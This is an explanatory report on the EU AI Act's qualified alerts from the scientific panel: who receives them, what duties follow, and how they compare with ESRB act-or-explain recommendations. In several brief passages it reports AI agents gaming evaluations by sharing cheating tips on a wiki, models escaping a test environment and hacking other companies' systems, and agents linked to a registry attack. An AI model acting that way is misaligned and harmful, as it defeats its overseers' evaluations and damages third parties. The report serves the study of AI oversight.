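# Expert alerts about AI models: who should receive them, and what must the recipient do?

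## What is an expert alert about an AI model, and what has to be decided about it?

An expert alert is a formal, reasoned warning about a specific AI model from a body of independent experts that cannot itself give orders. Article 90 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, allows a scientific panel to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission has recruited 60 experts for the panel. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they were appointed in a personal capacity in June 2026, so none of them represents a government or an employer.

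An alert does not itself change the model. Someone has to receive it, and the law has to settle what the recipient must then do. The addressee is the party to whom the experts send an alert and on whom any duty to respond falls. Most of the disagreement about expert alerts is about who the addressee should be and how much it should have to do in response.

In this report, a developer is the company that builds a model and makes it available. The AI Act calls this company a "provider", a term that under Article 3 also covers a company that has a model built for it and sells it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The Act calls firms that build someone else's model into their own product "downstream providers", and many of them are also deployers because they use the product themselves. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks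 and be built into many different products.

Systemic risk is the hardest term to define. In the AI Act, it means large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the Union market, either because so many people use the model or because of its effects on matters such as public health, security and fundamental rights. In finance, it means the risk that a whole system breaks down, as when one bank's failure causes others to fail. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act's definition is so open-ended that developers end up deciding much of what it covers. An expert alert gives people outside the company a say in what counts as systemic risk.

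### What a fixed threshold misses

A regulator needs a way to identify the few models that deserve close scrutiny, and the easiest is to set a numerical threshold in advance. The AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform while training a model. The law presumes that any general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that this approach has advantages, since a company can estimate the amount of computation before it builds the model, and whoever runs or monitors the data centre may be able to check it.

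But a threshold measures the computing power used in training, which is only a proxy for danger. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models trained below the threshold stay harmless. Developers can already undermine the second condition. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating models while they run, lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capability below the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of earlier models, expand an existing model, or let the finished model use far more computing power on each answer. None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* compares imposes any duty based on the computing power a model uses after training.

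Size can also mislead. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that a compute threshold may miss a small system deep inside critical infrastructure and catch a very large model that hardly anyone relies on.

Regulators could keep adjusting the compute threshold, but the California report expects that they would have to do so very often as training methods improve. It concludes that training compute may serve best as an initial filter, an easy way to decide whom to examine more closely. Even an up-to-date filter sorts models by category, so it would miss a model below the threshold that turned out to be unusually good at, say, writing malicious code. Someone has to examine that model and make a judgement. The AI Act allows the panel to do this and send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable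 risk at Union level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, whatever its training compute.

Article 90 covers only general-purpose models, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some systems trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field despite poor scores on general tests. A narrow model for designing biological agents could therefore escape both the threshold and the alert.

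### What regulators learn late

The other argument for expert alerts is about timing. Regulators depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them, and developers' record of disclosure from 2026 is mixed.

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because it feared that the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's, which had not been able to test the model, confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already run its own tests. In May the director of the AI Office told lawmakers that discussions with Anthropic had not led to access, IAPP reported. At the start of June, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity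 agency, was still only about to become the first EU body to get access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Europe's authorities knew about the danger because Anthropic had announced it, but they had no means of checking it. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, so a similar case might go differently now.

Two incidents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fit the argument better. In one, its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used a little-visited German programming wiki for about two months to swap tips on cheating in evaluations. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that independent researchers traced more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, and that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after the press had reported it. Reuters reports in *OpenAI has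 sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* that the European Commission did receive an incident report, but its spokesperson would not tell journalists when. It is therefore unknown how late the regulator learned of the episode.

The second incident concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, whose maintainers had to suspend new registrations in May after what looked like an attack. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that outside researchers did not attribute the activity to OpenAI's agents until September. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the AI Office knew about the incident by mid-September and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report. OpenAI says that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks,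 and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

Self-reporting does sometimes work. In July OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, and Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. Both developers told the Commission before the public knew, according to officials in a Reuters report carried by Euronext. But the wiki and RubyGems cases show that competent outsiders can notice things about a model before its developer has said anything in public. Those outsiders had no official channel like the panel and published their findings instead.

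An official panel would still need information about the model. Recital 163, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, provides for the panel to ask the Commission to require documents or information from a developer. Without that, a panel of 60 experts would have known as little about Mythos as the national agencies did.

### Alerts, orders and incident reports

It is easy to confuse an expert alert with two other documents that may concern the same model.

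An order comes from an authority with legal power over the company. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", whereas the panel needs only "reason to suspect" to issue an alert. An alert can therefore come much earlier than an order, and it will more often be wrong.

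An incident report is a developer's report about its own model. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes: a death or serious injury to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A laboratory test that reveals a dangerous ability nobody has yet used may therefore not count as an incident. Even a real escape may not have to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. An expert alert does not depend on harm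 having occurred or on the developer's view of its own conduct.

### Three possible addressees

The regulator can compel a developer to cooperate. The European Commission says its powers since August 2026 include requesting information, gaining access to a model for evaluation, and fining a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover. A regulator can also compare one company's answers with another's. However, it cannot repair a model itself, and the developer has to carry out every measure in Article 93.

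The developer can retrain the model, tighten its safeguards, withdraw it, or cut off a customer who misuses it. It also usually has better records of the model's behaviour than anyone outside the company. But it has the most to lose from taking an alert seriously. Its control is also limited if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because it can stop distributing them but cannot retrieve the copies.

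A deployer can stop using the model, or limit it to work where a failure would do little damage, without waiting for the regulator or the developer. It also knows where its own operations use the model, which the regulator and developer may not know. How much a deployer's action helps depends on the danger. Hacker and colleagues describe a single model underlying hundreds of applications, where one fault spreads to all of them at once. In that case, each deployer that stops using the model removes part of the problem. If the danger is that criminals will misuse the model, a law-abiding firm does little to protect itself by giving it up.

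### Five levels of consequence

Whoever the addressee is, the law can attach more or less to the alert. The table sets out five levels, from weakest to strongest.

| Level | What the addressee must do | What it remains free to do |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nothing | Ignore the alert |
| Duty to assess | Examine the alert and decide whether to do anything | Decide against action without justifying this to the experts |
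| Duty to reply | Assess the alert and tell the experts the outcome | Decline to act, with thin reasons or none |
| Act-or-explain duty | Do what the experts recommend, or give adequate reasons for not doing it | Decline, if the reasons are good enough |
| Duty to obey | Do what the experts recommend | Nothing, short of a legal challenge |

"Duty to respond" covers any obligation to answer an alert, from acknowledging it to acting on it or explaining why not ("act-or-explain"). The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, already relies on an act-or-explain duty.

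A duty to assess an alert is hard to enforce from outside, because outsiders cannot easily tell a careful review that ends in no action from a failure to review the alert at all. A duty to reply at least produces a document, but the reply can be empty. An act-or-explain duty tries to prevent this by requiring "adequate" reasons for not acting. Someone with enough technical knowledge must then judge whether the reasons are adequate, and the experts must have recommended something definite. Under the strongest duty, which is to do what the experts recommend, the alert becomes an order and the experts are in effect a regulator.

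The level of duty can differ between recipients. A law could require the regulator to give reasons and the developer to reply, while requiring nothing of deployers. A stronger duty isn't always better, because an alert may rest on suspicion, and a mistaken alert does more harm when recipients are required to do more in response.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. It borrows one rule from EU law. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, the panel can issue an alert only if at least a simple majority of its members agree. For a panel of 60, that means 31 members.

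A developer sells a general-purpose model that some 5,000 firms have built into their products. The model's safeguards make it refuse to help with cyberattacks. A majority of the panel suspects that, with the safeguards removed, the model can break into computer networks unaided.

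## What happens when the AI Act's scientific panel sends a qualified alert?

A qualified alert goes to the AI Office, which must evaluate it and decide whether to use the Commission's powers over the developer. The AI Act sets out when the panel may send an alert and what the Commission can do afterwards. Most of the steps in between are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (the panel regulation). The Commission adopted this regulation under Article 68 of the Act, so it wrote the rules for handling the alerts it receives.

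EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the alert procedure. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and gave the AI Office new powers over some systems built on general-purpose models. It did not change the articles that the alert procedure depends on, which are Articles 51, 52, 68, 90 to 94 and 101. The Commission's consolidated versions of *Article 52*, *Article 91* and *Article 92*, current to 27 July 2026, mark no passages as amended.

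Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the scientific panel to monitor models from August 2025, a year before its enforcement powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

### The grounds for an alert and what it must contain

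Point (a) of Article 90(1) covers a model that poses a concrete risk at Union level, while point (b) covers one that meets the legal conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk. A model meets those conditions if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes in any model above the compute threshold. It also meets them if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Those criteria include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size of the training data and the number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

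In the invented case, the suspicion that the model can break into computer networks on its own fits point (a). If the developer used less than 10²⁵ operations to train it, the panel could also cite point (b) and argue that the model belongs in the stricter category anyway.

The choice of ground matters because other articles refer only to point (a). Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model as presenting systemic risk "following a qualified alert" under that point, and Article 92 singles out the same kind of alert as a reason to evaluate a model. Oddly, Article 52(4) omits the ground that concerns classification, even though designation is a question of classification. The practical effect is probably small, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative and Article 51 mentions alerts without distinguishing between the grounds. Still, a careful panel would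 rely on point (a) whenever the facts allow it.

Article 90(3) requires the alert to give reasons and to include at least a point of contact at the developer, a description of the relevant facts, and any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself. The panel does not have to recommend anything. In the invented case, it could describe its evidence without saying whether the Commission should test the model, ask for stronger safeguards or take it off the market. The AI Office would then have to evaluate the suspicion without a proposal from the panel.

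### How the panel prepares an alert

Under Article 7 of the panel regulation, members of the panel may decide "at any time" to prepare an alert on their own initiative, without the Commission's permission. However, they may not be paid for this work, because Article 9 provides for paying experts only when the Commission has appointed them to a task that the AI Office requested. Most of the experts have academic jobs, so preparing an alert would take time away from their paid work.

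The panel can collect evidence in public. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outsiders. A hearing would suit researchers like those who traced the German wiki edits to OpenAI's agents. But the secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a hearing is a poor way to investigate a weakness that criminals could exploit.

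Information that only the developer holds is much harder to get. The panel cannot demand it. Article 91(3) says that the Commission "may" request it on the panel's behalf, and the panel regulation sets out the steps:

1. The panel needs a rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task. The Commission makes this appointment after consulting the chair, and it "may" do so, which means that an alert begun on the members' own initiative does not automatically have a rapporteur.
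2. At least a third of the members, 20 out of 60, must authorise the rapporteur to make the request.
3. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from a complete request to assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It may refuse.
5. If the Commission obtains the information, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task (normally two) may see it, for a limited time. The AI Office can still withhold it if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

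So the panel can start an alert on its own, but it needs the Commission's help to see a developer's internal test results. The restriction on access is also a problem under the voting rule, because an alert needs 31 of the panel's 60 votes. If three people have seen the decisive evidence, at least 28 of those votes must come from people who haven't. They would have to trust a summary from colleagues who have signed a declaration of confidentiality.

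Because the rule requires a majority of all members, an absence or an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The regulation's recitals justify the requirement by the consequences that an alert may have for a developer. That is a fair reason for caution, but the majority could be hard to reach in a body of part-time experts from many disciplines, few of whom will know much about any one danger. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, which normally treats members who do not object by a deadline as agreeing. Those rules determine whether the panel can use this method for alerts. The panel adopts the rules by simple majority, but on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The AI Office, which receives the alerts, runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, so the office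 has a say in how the panel votes on alerts.

### Two weeks at the AI Office

The panel sends alerts through a secure online interface, where it can also correct, modify or withdraw them. Article 19 of the panel regulation requires the AI Office, within two weeks of receiving the "complete" alert, to evaluate it and decide whether to launch any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. Before launching a measure, the AI Office must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit.

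Two weeks is not long for the AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, requires that the AI Office be given adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. But the deadline applies only to the decision whether to launch a measure. If the AI Office found the invented alert plausible, it could meet the deadline by sending the developer a request for information, and then take months to investigate.

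The AI Office can also postpone the deadline by asking for additional information at any time before it decides, because the alert then does not count as complete until the information arrives. If it asks the panel on the thirteenth day for the logs of the tests in which the model broke into a network, the two weeks run from the day it receives them. That request would be reasonable, since nobody could evaluate such a claim without the logs. However, the regulation sets no limit on the number of requests, so the AI Office could avoid deciding by continuing to ask. The regulation also allows the AI Office to put its questions to "the requesting member", a phrase that fits the rules on information requests better than an alert from the whole panel. It is unclear whether that member could answer alone or would need another vote.

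If the AI Office decides to launch a measure, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on it. Otherwise, the AI Office closes the alert. Article 19 does not require it to give the panel reasons or to tell the Board that it has closed the alert.

The omission stands out because the same regulation requires reasons elsewhere. The AI Office must state its reasons when it refuses a national market surveillance authority's request for help from the panel (Article 14(5)) or the panel's own request for a developer's information (Article 16(3)). The Digital Omnibus also lets a national authority ask the AI Office to act against certain AI systems that the office alone supervises, including those that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request.

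| Request to the AI Office | Time limit | What the AI Office owes if it declines |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert from the panel | Two weeks from a complete alert | Closes the alert, with no duty to give reasons |
| Panel's request for a developer's information | Two weeks from a complete request | Notice to the panel, with reasons |
| National authority's request for the panel's help | Two weeks from a complete request | Notice to the authority, with reasons |
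| National authority's request to act on an AI system | Four months | Its reasons for not using its powers |

Under these rules, a national authority that complains about a developer's chatbot can therefore expect an explanation, but a majority of the panel that warns about the model inside the chatbot cannot, though the general EU-law duty to give reasons might require one. The difference is hard to justify. A refusal to share a developer's secrets with the panel already has to come with reasons and is subject to the same two-week limit, so neither confidentiality nor speed can explain it.

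Reasons would be useful because a closed alert can mean several things. The AI Office may have found the suspicion baseless, or it may have preferred to talk to the developer informally. The European Commission's explanatory page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that the Commission's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that it reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Such a dialogue is not a measure under Articles 91 to 93, so on a literal reading the AI Office would have to close the alert even while it was discussing the danger with the developer. It would also have to close the alert if the Commission planned only to designate the model under Article 52, which Article 19 does not list. The panel could not tell from the closure alone whether to drop the matter or look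 for better evidence.

### Does an alert oblige the Commission to investigate?

Two phrases in the Act seem to conflict. Under Article 90(2), the Commission "may exercise the powers" in the Act to assess the matter after an alert, but Recital 163 refers to alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". One could argue from the word "trigger" that lawmakers expected an investigation to follow every alert.

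The argument is weak. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot create an obligation that the article leaves out, and "may" is the usual legal word for a choice. Under the panel regulation, too, the AI Office "shall evaluate" an alert but then decides "whether" to launch a measure. The recital and the article are also compatible if the follow-up that every alert triggers is the AI Office's own evaluation, which could lead to a formal investigation. On the five-level scale, the AI Office therefore has a duty to assess, with a deadline, but it can lawfully take no further action after assessing an alert.

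### Must anyone publish the alert?

Publishing alerts could put pressure on the AI Office even without a duty to give reasons, since journalists and members of the European Parliament could ask what it had done about them. Article 12 of the panel regulation requires the panel to work transparently, but its list of what the secretariat must put online does not mention alerts. The list includes the members' names, their declarations of interest and the rules of procedure. It also includes "opinions or recommendations" from the panel's tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act, unless publishing them would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the Union's strategic interests.

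Qualified alerts arguably count as opinions. Alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), according to the overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and a reasoned warning from a panel of experts is an opinion in the ordinary sense of the word. But the regulation tends to name alerts separately where it covers them. The rule on hearings, for example, refers to tasks under "Article 68(3) and 90". Another reason to treat alerts differently is that they are sent through a secure channel and may describe an unfixed weakness.

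Article 12 is best read as not clearly requiring publication, but nothing in it forbids the secretariat to publish the fact that an alert exists, or a version without the sensitive parts. In the invented case, a notice that the panel had sent an alert about the model's cyber capabilities would give the 5,000 firms useful information without helping an attacker much. Without such a notice, those firms might learn of the alert only if the Commission acted on it in public. For example, the Commission could designate the model as having systemic risk, and Article 52(6) requires it to publish a list of such models. It would not have to disclose in the list that an alert had led to the designation.

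### What the Commission can do to the developer

The mildest formal step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act requires developers to draw up, or for any other information it needs to assess whether the developer complies. The developer must answer by the deadline the Commission sets.

The AI Office can go further and evaluate the model under Article 92. After consulting the Board, it may do this either to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The second ground applies only to "models with systemic risk". If the invented model fell below the compute threshold and nobody had yet classified it, the Commission would apparently have to designate it first, or justify the evaluation as a check on compliance. Designation may therefore have to come early for models below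 the threshold, where an alert adds most.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in July, allows evaluators' access to extend to the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This matters for the invented alert because the panel's suspicion concerns the model with its safeguards removed, and an evaluator who could only use the finished product would run into the same refusals as any customer. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require it.

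The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators directly, without the open call normally required for other experts. The people who raised the alert could then test the model themselves. They would know what to look for, but a developer could fairly object that they were checking their own suspicion. The developer may submit reasoned observations if it believes that an expert fails to meet the legal criteria, and the Commission can end the appointment if the observations prove that the expert does not meet them.

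If the evaluation bears out the panel's suspicion, the Commission can request the measures in Article 93. The article requires an evaluation before the Commission requests measures to reduce a systemic risk, but its clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not repeat that condition. It seems unlikely that lawmakers wanted withdrawal to be easier to request than a new safeguard, and every request must be "necessary and appropriate", but the text allows that reading. A developer can also offer commitments during a dialogue with the AI Office. The Commission can then make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The invented case might well end with a promise of stronger safeguards and no formal finding about whether the panel was right.

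Although the Act calls all of these "requests", a developer that ignores one risks a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information or access, gives misleading answers, or fails to carry out a measure. It cannot fine a developer simply because its model turns out to be dangerous.

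The Commission's emergency powers have a similar limit. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. But the 2026 regulation also requires a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act. If the hypothetical developer had complied with the Act and its model could still break into networks, the Commission would have to use the slower procedure in Article 93.

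Developers have substantial procedural protection throughout. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, a law firm's annotated text of that provision, they have the rights that EU product law gives companies dealing with market surveillance authorities. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Commission opens such proceedings and then drops them, it must close them by a formal decision. If the case began with a complaint from a downstream provider, the Commission must first let that provider give its views. The panel has no equivalent right when the AI Office closes an alert.

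Unlike the other steps, designation under Article 52(4) changes the developer's continuing obligations. A developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation after six months, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

### What a case for designation looks like: ESM3

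*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the kind of argument the panel would need for a model below the compute threshold. ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. The two larger versions are available only through the company's servers, which filter requests for safety.

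The paper assesses the danger using a "biorisk chain" of seven steps, from intending to carry out a biological attack to releasing a pathogen. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing an agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, based on the model's documentation and not checked by experiment, and that the chain combines obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access into a single step. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. This might be enough to give a panel "reason to suspect", but it would be a weak basis for telling a company that its model poses a systemic risk.

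Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Commission could designate ESM3 despite its modest training compute. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, which they take as a sign that lawmakers had biological dangers in mind. They also say that ESM3 is among the most capable models in its field.

The paper's compute figure needs checking. It attributes 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the Act's threshold, to the smallest version of the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data. With the paper's own figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, that gives roughly 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, about 165 times fewer. The higher figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, far better. The difference matters because the paper's main concern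 is the version that anyone can download. If the panel made the same mistake in an alert, the AI Office could easily justify closing it.

The biggest obstacle is that only a general-purpose model can be designated, and the Act does not define the "significant generality" this requires. One recital favours including ESM3, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training (learning from data without human labels) as general. The Commission's guidelines favour excluding it. Their indicative test is training compute above 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. ESM3 produces proteins and takes no human language as input. If the rule of thumb is right, the downloadable version also fails the compute part of the test, which Qureshi and colleagues thought it passed easily.

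The guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment, so the panel could send an alert arguing that a model which performs many different tasks within biology is general enough. The AI Office would then have two weeks from a complete alert to decide whether to depart from the Commission's own guidelines. If it refused, the panel would need to see the reasons, because the disagreement would be a legal one that better laboratory evidence would not settle.

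Qureshi and colleagues prefer that the Commission designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines, both of which it can do without new legislation. They also consider amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, even if it is not general-purpose. Lawmakers would then have to change Article 90 too, because both of its grounds for an alert are limited to general-purpose models.

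## How does a qualified alert differ from an act-or-explain recommendation?

The biggest difference is whether the recipient must explain a decision not to act. The AI Office can close a qualified alert without giving the panel reasons. A public authority that does not follow a recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) must justify its inaction to the ESRB and to the EU's main political institutions. However, a recommendation proposes a remedy, while an alert may report just a suspicion. The ESRB also issues warnings, which need not propose anything and so resemble alerts more closely.

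The European Parliament and Council created the ESRB after the 2008 financial crisis through *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010). The ESRB doesn't supervise individual banks and cannot give orders to anyone.

### Warnings and recommendations

Under Article 16 of that regulation, the ESRB issues a warning when it identifies a significant risk. Where appropriate, it also issues a recommendation for remedial action, which must include a timeline for the response. According to the Czech National Bank's *ESRB Warnings and Recommendations*, the ESRB monitors what happens after a warning and then considers whether a recommendation is needed.

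Both documents go to public authorities. ESRB recommendations can be addressed to the EU itself, member states, the European Central Bank in its role as a supervisor, the European agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, national supervisors, and the authorities that wind up failing banks. The Commission can also receive recommendations about EU legislation. The list doesn't include banks. It begins with "in particular", so it may not be exhaustive, but only the addressees it names have a duty to respond. If the ESRB is worried about a bank's behaviour, it has to persuade a supervisor to act, much as the scientific panel has to persuade the AI Office.

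The regulation's act-or-explain duty, set out in Article 17, applies to recommendations but not to warnings. The addressee of a recommendation must tell the European Parliament, the Council (where national governments sit), the Commission and the ESRB what it has done in response, and must "substantiate any inaction".

A separate law goes further for the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors. Article 36 of the EBA's founding regulation requires it to discuss an ESRB warning or recommendation no later than the next meeting of its Board of Supervisors, and to decide what to do within its powers. If it does not act, it must explain why to the ESRB, which informs the Parliament and the Council. The EBA must therefore explain inaction even when a warning recommends no specific action. Its position is the closest in EU financial law to that of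 the AI Office, since both are specialised EU bodies that receive expert warnings and have their own legal powers.

A recent case shows what the ordinary duty means for the Commission, which includes the AI Office. The *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 September 2025* (2025) concerns stablecoins, crypto-assets designed to hold a steady value. In some schemes, a company in the EU and a partner outside it issue interchangeable coins and divide the reserves. The ESRB feared that in a crisis, holders from inside and outside the EU would demand their money from the EU company, whose reserves might not be enough. It recommended that the Commission treat these schemes as not permitted under existing law, and asked for a report by 31 December 2025. It also proposed safeguards in case the Commission disagreed.

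In October 2025 the Commission's statements to the press suggested that it did not share the ESRB's main concerns, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The Commission could decline to follow the recommendation, but Article 17 required it to justify that choice to the ESRB, the Parliament and the Council.

### Who decides whether an explanation is good enough

The General Board, the ESRB's decision-making body, judges the replies. Under the ESRB's (2016) compliance handbook, a team from the member institutions, ideally including people who drafted the recommendation, examines the replies. At least two assessors review each addressee, and nobody assesses their own country or institution. An authority that receives a poor grade can offer further explanation before the General Board approves the report. If the authority still disagrees, it can ask for an annex that records its objection.

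The assessors grade action on a scale from 0 (non-compliant) to 1 (fully compliant), in steps of 0.25. Inaction earns the same 1 as full compliance if the authority has explained it completely and with good reasons, and a 0 if it has not. Under the handbook, an authority can justify inaction, for example, on the grounds that the risk does not affect it.

The ESRB then calculates a weighted average, which can hide a bad explanation. In the handbook's worked example, an authority receives seven grades, one of them for inaction that it explained well. Its average of 0.78 makes it "largely compliant". If the explanation had been inadequate, the average would have fallen only to about 0.70, still within that category, which starts at 0.65. The full compliance report gives reasons for each grade, but anyone who looked only at the overall result would miss the inadequate explanation.

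If the General Board decides that an authority has not followed a recommendation or has failed to justify its inaction, it informs the authority, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant European agencies. For a public recommendation, the Parliament can also invite the ESRB's chair, the president of the European Central Bank, to present the decision. The authority can ask to take part in an exchange of views. The ESRB cannot impose fines. According to the handbook, it relies on peer pressure and public reports about who has complied.

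A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024) describes an assessment that found every addressee fully or largely compliant with a recommendation on the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times. It is hard to know how much the act-or-explain duty achieved, because supervisors may have wanted to follow the guidance anyway, and the assessors came from the same group of institutions as the addressees.

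The process is also slow. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2026), published in January, covers a recommendation issued in September 2019. The ESRB's June compliance report (2026) covers one from December 2021 about coordinating the response to large cyber incidents. The delays are partly deliberate, since the ESRB can set deadlines years away. But the European agencies had delivered their final report on one part of the cyber recommendation by 16 July 2025, and the ESRB's assessment took about eleven more months.

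### The two instruments compared

| | Qualified alert | ESRB recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Scientific panel of 60 outside experts | General Board, mostly heads of central banks and financial authorities |
| Addressee | AI Office | EU bodies, member states and public financial authorities |
| Subject | One general-purpose AI model | A risk to the financial system, often one that is building up |
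| Vote | Majority of all members (31 of 60) | Two-thirds of votes cast, normally with at least two-thirds of voting members present |
| Deadline | Two weeks from a complete alert | Set in each recommendation |
| Duty | Assess the alert and decide whether to launch a measure | Act or explain |
| Reasons for inaction | Not required by the panel regulation | Required, and they must be adequate |
| Judge of the reply | Nobody | General Board |
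| Publicity | No clear duty to publish | General Board decides case by case, by a two-thirds majority |
| Sanction for a poor reply | None | Criticism before the Parliament and Council, and often in public; no fine |

The subjects can be more alike than the table suggests. The stablecoin recommendation dealt with a new kind of product that only two entities were authorised to offer in September 2025. The ESRB could therefore act on a fairly narrow danger before it spread.

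To report a suspicion in an alert, the panel needs broader support than the ESRB needs for a confidential warning. An alert always needs 52% of the panel. Going by the list in Article 6 of the ESRB regulation, 37 members of the General Board can vote, so the normal quorum is 25. If only 25 attend, 17 votes (46% of all voting members) are enough for a recommendation and 13 (35%) are enough for a confidential warning. With full attendance, a recommendation needs 25 votes (68%) and a confidential warning needs 19 (51%).

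The ESRB's warnings and recommendations also reach more readers. Even when the ESRB keeps one confidential, it sends a copy to the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the European supervisory agencies, all of which can ask the addressee what it has done. A qualified alert goes only to the AI Office, which need not tell anyone else about it before closing it. This difference may matter as much as the duty to give reasons, because a document is much easier to ignore when nobody else has seen it.

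### The invented alert under both sets of rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the panel sends its alert about the invented model, which it suspects can break into computer networks. If the alert is complete, the AI Office must decide by 15 March whether to launch a measure.

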